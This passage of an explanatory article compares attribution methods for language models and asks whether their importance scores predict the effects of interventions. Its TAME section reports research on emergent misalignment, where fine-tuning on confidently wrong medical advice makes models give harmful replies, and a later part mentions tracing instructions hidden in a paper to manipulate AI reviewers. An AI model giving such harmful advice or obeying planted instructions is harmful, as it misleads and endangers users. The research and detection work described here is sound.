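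PIZZA also splits the prompt into tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer in place of GPT-3.5's. This matters little when PIZZA deletes text, because GPT-3.5 receives the shortened prompt as text and tokenizes it itself. It matters more when PIZZA replaces a token with a similar one, because GPT-2 then determines which tokens count as similar.

Any instruction that lets the model reason before it answers could have corrected the answer about John, whatever its score. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 16 short stories about people's beliefs, 20 times each. Telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points. Adding two worked examples brought the total gain to 41 points, for an accuracy of 91 per cent.

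*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) describes a standard version of this puzzle, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The text states that she can't see inside and that she reads the label, and the model in that study gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. Leap's prompt never mentions whether John reads the label or can see into the box. Adding that he reads the label and can't see inside, after "John enters the room", might also produce "pencils", even though the tokens there scored 0.09 or less.

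### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs a control, which here is an edit of similar size to a low-scoring phrase. "Enters the room" scored 0.03 per token, so the control could change it to "walks into the kitchen". Suppose that, over many such stories, rewriting the instruction raises accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent and the control raises it to 70 per cent. Most of the improvement would then come from changing the prompt at all, much as blank lines alone shifted the choice between flights. Changing the instruction to "Reply with 1 word" would show whether the one-word limit matters or only its wording.

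Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, ran a test of this kind on similar puzzles, though without importance scores. In their stories the container is transparent, so Anna can see that it holds ice cream although the label says "jam". GPT-4 usually answered as if she believed the label. They added different sentences after "She reads the label" and ran each of 14 stories 20 times:

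| Added sentence | Correct answers from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Then, she looks at the container | 40% |
| … and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| … and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| … and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Telling the model that Anna recognises the ice cream gains 70 points. The nearly identical sentence about the label gains 7 points, and the one about visualising gains 35. After these controls, the effect of recognition is still large, but it is about half of what a comparison of only the first and last rows would suggest.

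It also helps to test the edit on new examples and on another task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) did both with attention heads in GPT-2. Huang used 100 examples to find the five heads whose removal most harmed the model's ability to copy a sequence of words, then removed them on 100 other examples. The log-probability of the correct word fell by 0.41, compared with an average of 0.03 for 1,000 random sets of five heads. But removing the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by about 0.27, and a larger repeat found no reliable sign that the harm was specific to copying. Similarly, if Leap's new instruction improved GPT-3.5's answers to every kind of question, it wouldn't explain what went wrong with John.

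### Scores for the words of bad medical advice

TAME includes a control, but it scores the tokens of a training text rather than a prompt. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it give harmful replies to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice about a subject such as health, law, careers or car maintenance. Masud and Parvez asked which words in such advice cause this effect.

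They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 7,000 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. The changes that this training made to the model are available as a separate set of weights, so Masud and Parvez could run the model with and without them. The score of token $y_i$ in an answer is

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

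where $x$ is the question and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. If training raised the probability of "completely" from 2 to 20 per cent at some point in an answer, the token would score $\ln 10$, or 2.3. A high score means that training taught the model to write the token there. It doesn't mean that the token caused the misalignment, as Masud and Parvez acknowledge.

In Llama, medical terms make up 2.9 per cent of the text but account for 0.44 per cent of the total score of the top-scoring 1 per cent of tokens. Words that Masud and Parvez associate with unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "just" and "perfectly", make up 5.3 per cent of the text and account for 12.9 per cent of that total. The pattern in a Qwen model was similar.

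Rare words could produce this pattern by themselves. A probability can't exceed 1, so $s_i$ can't exceed $-\log p_{\text{before}}$, the token's surprisal. A token that already had a probability of 90 per cent can score at most 0.11, while one that started at 1 per cent can score up to 4.6. To control for this, Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into five equal groups by surprisal. Within each group, they divided the share of certainty words among the top-scoring tokens by their share of the whole group:

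| Model | Least surprising fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most surprising fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

A value of 2 means certainty words are twice as common among the top-scoring tokens as in the whole group. The excess remains in Llama, but rarity explains much of it in Qwen.

Even in Llama, it is doubtful that the scores reflect certainty rather than content. The list of certainty words includes "not", "skip", "avoid", "safe" and "unnecessary". In a sentence such as "It is safe to skip the antibiotic", "safe" and "skip" are part of the false advice, not just of its confident tone. The list of medical terms has only 50 words.

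### Hiding the top-scoring tokens during training

For the causal test, Masud and Parvez trained smaller models on the same answers, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} -\log p(y_i)$$

Here $K$ is the set of tokens that count towards the loss, and $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to token $y_i$, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce $\mathcal{L}$. Leaving a token out of $K$ means the model isn't trained to produce it, but the token stays in the text as context for later words. This avoids the broken sentences that deletion creates.

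They trained one model on all the tokens, one with the top-scoring 40 per cent hidden, and one with a random 40 per cent hidden. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. GPT-4o rated the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Training | Misaligned replies, Llama-3.2-1B | Misaligned replies, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
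|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% hidden | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% hidden | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Hiding the top-scoring tokens cut misaligned replies from 69 to 3 in Llama (23-fold) and from 36 to 1 in Qwen (36-fold). The drop is large in both model families, but the exact factors are uncertain, since one more misaligned reply from Qwen would have halved its factor. Masud and Parvez also trained only one model per condition.

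Hiding random tokens left Llama's misalignment rate almost unchanged, and Qwen's rose, but by less than the uncertainty in the figures. So training on 40 per cent fewer tokens doesn't prevent misalignment, and it matters which tokens are hidden. The PIZZA example lacks this comparison.

The random mask matches the number of hidden tokens but not their surprisal. High-scoring tokens tend to be surprising (correlation 0.68), and surprising tokens contribute most to the loss, so hiding them may simply prevent the model from learning much. Wu, Tam and colleagues found such an effect in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), where they trained models on programming problems. Hiding roughly the most surprising quarter of the tokens reduced the size of the change to Llama 3 8B's weights from 17.75 to 0.55. Gemma 2 2B's performance on other tasks fell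 by 38 per cent after ordinary training and by 9 per cent when random tokens were hidden, but did not fall when the most surprising tokens were hidden.

Wu and colleagues studied forgetting, not misalignment, but the same mechanism could keep a model close to its original, well-behaved state. TAME's other results are compatible with this. With the top-scoring tokens hidden, Llama's average alignment rating was 93.5, close to the untrained model's 95.2. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 12.5 on unseen bad advice, twice that of the fully trained model. Perplexity was 3.7 times as high as with random hiding on certainty words, but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. Masud and Parvez see this as a sign that the model learned the medical content without the tone. They didn't report the untrained model's perplexity or ask the trained models medical questions,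 so the model may have learned little of either.

A better control would hide tokens that are just as surprising but have lower scores. Masud and Parvez leave this to future work. Certainty words are 5.3 per cent of the text, so they can make up at most 13 per cent of the hidden tokens. The experiment is therefore evidence for the ranking as a whole, but it can't show that confident wording causes misalignment. To test that, researchers could hide only the certainty words and compare the result with hiding the same number of equally surprising other words.

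### Prediction, intervention and control

| | PIZZA example | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Changing the instruction will change the reply | Hiding high-scoring tokens will reduce misalignment |
| Intervention | A new instruction in one prompt | New training, then 800 replies per model |
| Control | None | Hiding equally many random tokens |
| Main rival explanation | Any clearer or less restrictive prompt would help | Hiding surprising tokens weakens training |

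A high PIZZA score implies that changing the word will make the original reply less likely, but not that the new reply will be correct, so it predicts less than Leap's result might suggest. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a measured behaviour over a set of prompts, and Leap's set contains only one prompt.

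An older experiment shows that an intervention without a control can mislead. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 77 to 0.5 per cent, so almost any importance map would have seemed to identify vital pixels. After they retrained the classifier on the altered photographs, its accuracy was 64 per cent. When they instead replaced the highest-scoring pixels and retrained, several popular scoring methods did no better than random choice. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this test favours blurry maps.

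Neither Leap nor Masud and Parvez tested what happens when only low-scoring words change. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested both ends of a ranking, but they scored whole training examples rather than words. They trained OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, with 12 training runs per condition. When they used all the examples, about 45 per cent of the model's replies were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this, removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

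Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate each example for overconfidence. The ratings correlated only moderately with the influence scores, and choosing training examples by traits like this changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. Overconfident wording may therefore be part of why training on bad advice is harmful, but it doesn't account for most of the difference between examples.

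## Methods built to predict what an intervention will do

Leap and the TAME researchers computed their scores first and changed the text afterwards, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues use changes to the text to develop the scoring method. Their method, AT2, starts from a model's attention weights and learns from thousands of text removals how much to rely on each attention head. In the password test, AT2 put almost 80 per cent of its score on irrelevant text.

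### Learning which attention heads to rely on

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and lists the lengths of a kicker's three field goals: 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model writes this sentence, one head attends to the three distances in the report, and two others attend to unrelated parts. Averaging over all heads mixes useful and useless attention, and here the token with the highest average score seems arbitrary.

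AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient. The score of piece $i$ of the prompt is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to that piece, averaged over the tokens of the reply. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are the same for every prompt.

To learn them, the researchers hide each piece of a prompt with a probability of one half and record the probability $p(z)$ that the model still assigns to its original reply. They repeat this for many prompts and choose the coefficients that maximise the correlation between

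$$\sum_i z_i \tau_i \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit resembles LIME's, but LIME needs new removals for every prompt, while AT2 reuses what it learned about the heads.

Training AT2 takes 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a reply takes less than half the time of a single run. A separate linear model for each reply needs at least 32 runs to be about as accurate, so AT2 takes less computation in total after roughly 2,000 replies.

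Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by hiding the five highest-scoring pieces and measuring the drop in the reply's log-probability, and by checking how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient method in both tests, and about as well as separate linear models fitted to many removals. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

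These results are compatible with a low hit ratio in the password test, because a method can predict removals well while most of its score is on text that doesn't matter. In the earlier example, 50 relevant tokens score 0.2 each and 10,000 irrelevant ones score 0.01 each, for a hit ratio of 9 per cent. Suppose that only the relevant tokens affect the answer, all by the same amount. If we repeatedly hide a random half of the tokens, the predicted effects still have a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, because the irrelevant tokens' total barely changes from one removal to the next.

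This doesn't justify the dark shading on "the". AT2 assigns coefficients to attention heads rather than tokens, so if a useful head also attends to "the", the word receives part of the attribution score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the methods choose a single word. They took 5,000 neutral prompts, replaced the highest-scoring word in each with "negative", and had Mistral-7B continue the text. The share of negative continuations rose from 53.6 to 69.3 per cent when AT2 chose the word, and to 80.2 per cent when TokenSHAP did. With "positive" as the new word, the two methods performed almost equally. AT2 did better at choosing text to discard: in the test that deleted low-scoring tokens from long prompts, it beat the other existing methods when only a tenth of the tokens remained.

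AT2 also doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs. Its training removes half of the prompt at a time by blocking attention to it, and the model may react to the gaps as well as to the missing information.

### A model that has seen missing words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem by changing the model. In this paper from August 2026, the company Guide Labs defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance $\xi$:

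$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change in the output token's logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the scores predict. The other condition, validity, requires that the model's training included the kind of altered input that the intervention creates. A score could predict exactly what happens when someone deletes "repeat" and still fail on validity, because the model had never learned what to do with such a fragment.

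Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to restore tokens that had been replaced with a mask marker. The model writes a reply in blocks of 64 tokens, and each block starts as a row of masks. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already masked words during fine-tuning so that inputs with missing words would resemble the model's training data. Guide Labs masked text from the start of training, and when it later trained Steerling to follow instructions, it masked parts of the user's message as well as the reply.

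In that last stage, the share of masked tokens was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Shapley values weight shortened prompts in the same way, so the training covers the fragments used to compute them. The match is imperfect because the training masked the reply at the same rate as the prompt, whereas someone testing a prompt would usually remove a word or two and have the model write the whole reply.

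A trained mask also changes what a removal measures. To predict the reply to "[mask] the word green" as well as possible, a model has to average over the words that could be behind the mask:

$$p(r \mid x_{i \leftarrow \text{mask}}) = \sum_t B(t)\, p(r \mid x_{i \leftarrow t})$$

The right-hand side is the average in Shilpika and colleagues' score. In a perfectly trained model, masking would therefore, like their score, separate the command verb from the named word without a foil. It would also have the same weakness, since a low value could mean either that a word is unnecessary or that it is easy to guess.

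Guide Labs, however, computes Steerling's published scores with integrated gradients rather than by masking one word at a time. The method follows a line from the mask's embedding, used as the reference input, to the word's embedding. Training included both endpoints but none of the blended embeddings in between. Masking each word directly would avoid these blends but require one extra run per word.

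The measured results for Steerling mostly concern its concepts rather than its input tokens. The model passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, including more than 33,000 labelled topics and styles. In the final model, concepts accounted for 89 per cent of the size of the logits, but this figure includes concepts without labels. A language model rated how well the labelled concepts matched the tokens they favoured, giving an average of 3.81 out of 5. The other two metrics measure how accurately the model detects concepts and how well it separates labelled from unlabelled ones. None of the four metrics shows whether a prompt token's score predicts the effect of masking that token.

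Guide Labs did test interventions on the concepts. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state while it wrote scored 1.148 out of 2 for fluency and presence of the concept combined. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156, but with an earlier version of the model.

Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Too much masking during training can also damage a model. Trained on the same data, Steerling scored 41.6 per cent on MMLU with evenly distributed masking rates but 28.0 per cent with rates centred on 80 per cent. Because the approach requires training the model, it can't explain why an existing model such as GPT-4o mini answered "Reflection".

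### Using the score to choose the next word

*Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, 2025) uses importance scores to write the reply. In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for a description of Edinburgh and includes the instruction "Your response must include the keyword 'royal'". The model has written "Edinburgh is a historic city, famous for its", and the most likely next word is "festival".

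Their method takes the five most probable next tokens and drops any with a probability below 5 per cent. For each remaining candidate $c$, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the candidate's logit among the prompt tokens. The method then adds up the scores of the tokens in the instruction, $R$, and writes the candidate with the highest total:

$$S(c) = \sum_{i \in R} r_i(c)$$

Suppose "festival" has a probability of 45 per cent and a logit of 20, and "royal" has a probability of 6 per cent and a logit of 18. If the instruction accounts for 4 of the 20 and 7 of the 18, the model writes "royal".

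The scores must be able to go below zero because some instructions forbid a word. When the user's instruction was not to use "night", that word in the instruction gave the candidate "night" a negative score. Raw attention weights are never negative, so they could lead the method to choose the word the user had forbidden.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the method on prompts with 25 types of checkable rule, such as required words, length limits and output formats. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed every rule, with a quality rating in brackets. The rating covers only replies that followed every rule, and is the percentage of "yes" answers a language model gave to questions about how useful those replies were.

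| Model | Most probable token | Context-aware decoding | Attribution at every token | Attribution when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 (81.3) | 73.9 (72.6) | 79.1 (73.2) | 74.5 (76.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2 (74.1) | 67.3 (67.4) | 70.1 (67.4) | 70.4 (70.6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 (82.3) | 81.0 (73.2) | 86.0 (78.4) | 86.7 (81.4) |

Llama followed the rules much more often, but its replies became less useful. One prompt asked for a riddle that contained "afternoon" and "distressed" but no commas. Llama normally left out "distressed". With attribution at every token, it included both words in one long, unpunctuated sentence. The version in the last column uses attribution only where the model's probabilities are unusually spread out, which is about a fifth of the time. It produced a proper riddle with both words. In Gemma, attribution at every token wasn't worthwhile, because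 it improved rule-following only slightly and lowered quality by almost four points.

Gradient times input improved rule-following less than relevance propagation did, and not in every model. In Llama, it raised the rate to 70.8 per cent with no loss of quality. Multiplying the rule-following rate by the quality percentage gives 57.9 per cent for both methods in Llama.

Context-aware decoding is an important comparison because it uses a real intervention. It runs the model with and without the instruction and favours tokens that the instruction makes more likely. The attribution method did better in all three models, but context-aware decoding changes the probabilities themselves instead of choosing from a shortlist, so the difference may not come from the scores. A closer comparison would choose from the same shortlist by the measured effect of deleting the instruction:

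$$\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x_{-R})$$

This needs one extra run per token of the reply, while attribution needs up to five backward passes, one for each candidate. If it worked as well as attribution, there would be little reason to compute the attribution.

Even with perfect scores, the method can produce "royal" only if the word is already on the shortlist. Someone also has to mark which part of the prompt is the instruction.

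### Scores for passages and scores for words

The gain in Llama shows that the instruction's total score helps to separate good candidates from bad ones, but not that the scores for individual words within it are right. If a method gives "must" a score of 5 and "royal" a score of 1 when the scores should be reversed, the total is still 6 and the model writes the same word.

Errors that are the same for every candidate also have no effect on the choice. *MIRROR* (2026), which uses the same kind of relevance propagation to study prompts for optimisation problems, reports that the first token can collect so much of the score that it hides the other tokens, and its heat maps leave that token out. In attribution-guided decoding, a first token that gave "festival" and "royal" the same large score would not affect the choice between them, much as shared effects cancel in a contrastive explanation.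 Komorowski and colleagues do show heat maps in which a required word, "intern", scores highly for the candidate "intern", but these are illustrations, and the method could reach the same overall success rate without heat maps like these.

Other work also supports scoring larger pieces of text. AT2 learned its coefficients from single tokens but still worked well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to score whole sentences. Datta, Wang and colleagues found in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that integrated gradients reliably captured the influence of each worked example in a prompt. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

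Total attribution scores favour longer passages, as the password test showed. Attribution-guided decoding avoids this problem because it compares the same instruction's total across different candidates. Anyone comparing a page with a sentence has to correct for length, or remove each in turn and measure the effect.

A passage can also be too large a unit. *TokenShapley* (2025) describes a model that recommends a medicine from a medical database. The user may need to see that the recommendation depends on both "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity", and a single highlighted sentence could miss one of them. If a sentence contains several numbers, its score can't show which one the model used, so the individual words have to be ranked correctly.

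### When a score is worth its cost

The best practical argument for attribution is that it narrows a search. Deleting each word of "Say the word green" in turn takes four runs, but doing the same for every token of a 10,000-token document takes 10,000. Once trained, AT2 scores all those tokens in less time than one run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to shorten the context for 4,000 questions that each require facts from two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the model's answers, and by more than pruning with a separate linear model fitted to 32 removals.

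Attribution can also help find text that someone planted to manipulate a model. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to trace an output back to the passages responsible, and it located instructions hidden in a scientific paper to influence reviews written by language models. Scoring the passages first also made existing detectors better at finding such instructions in long texts. For this purpose, the planted instruction only has to rank near the top by attribution score. A person can then delete it and see whether the review changes.

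Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic text. Replacing the tokens that AT2 flagged as responsible with spaces lowered the average toxicity rating from 0.53 to 0.28, while replacing those that TokenSHAP flagged lowered it to 0.41. Blanking out any words might have reduced toxicity somewhat, but the gap between the two methods suggests that the choice of words mattered.

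Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that influenced a statement from sources that support it. A planted instruction, for example, may influence a statement without supporting it, so a reader who treats a high-scoring passage as a citation still has to check whether it supports the statement.

Rerunning the model is usually the better choice for a short prompt or for a decision about one particular edit. It takes two runs, or a few more if the replies are random, and works through any API, whereas AT2, Steerling's scores and attribution-guided decoding all need access to the model's internals. Their scores also can't replace a rerun when someone wants to know the effect of a rewording, such as changing "Flight" to "Option".
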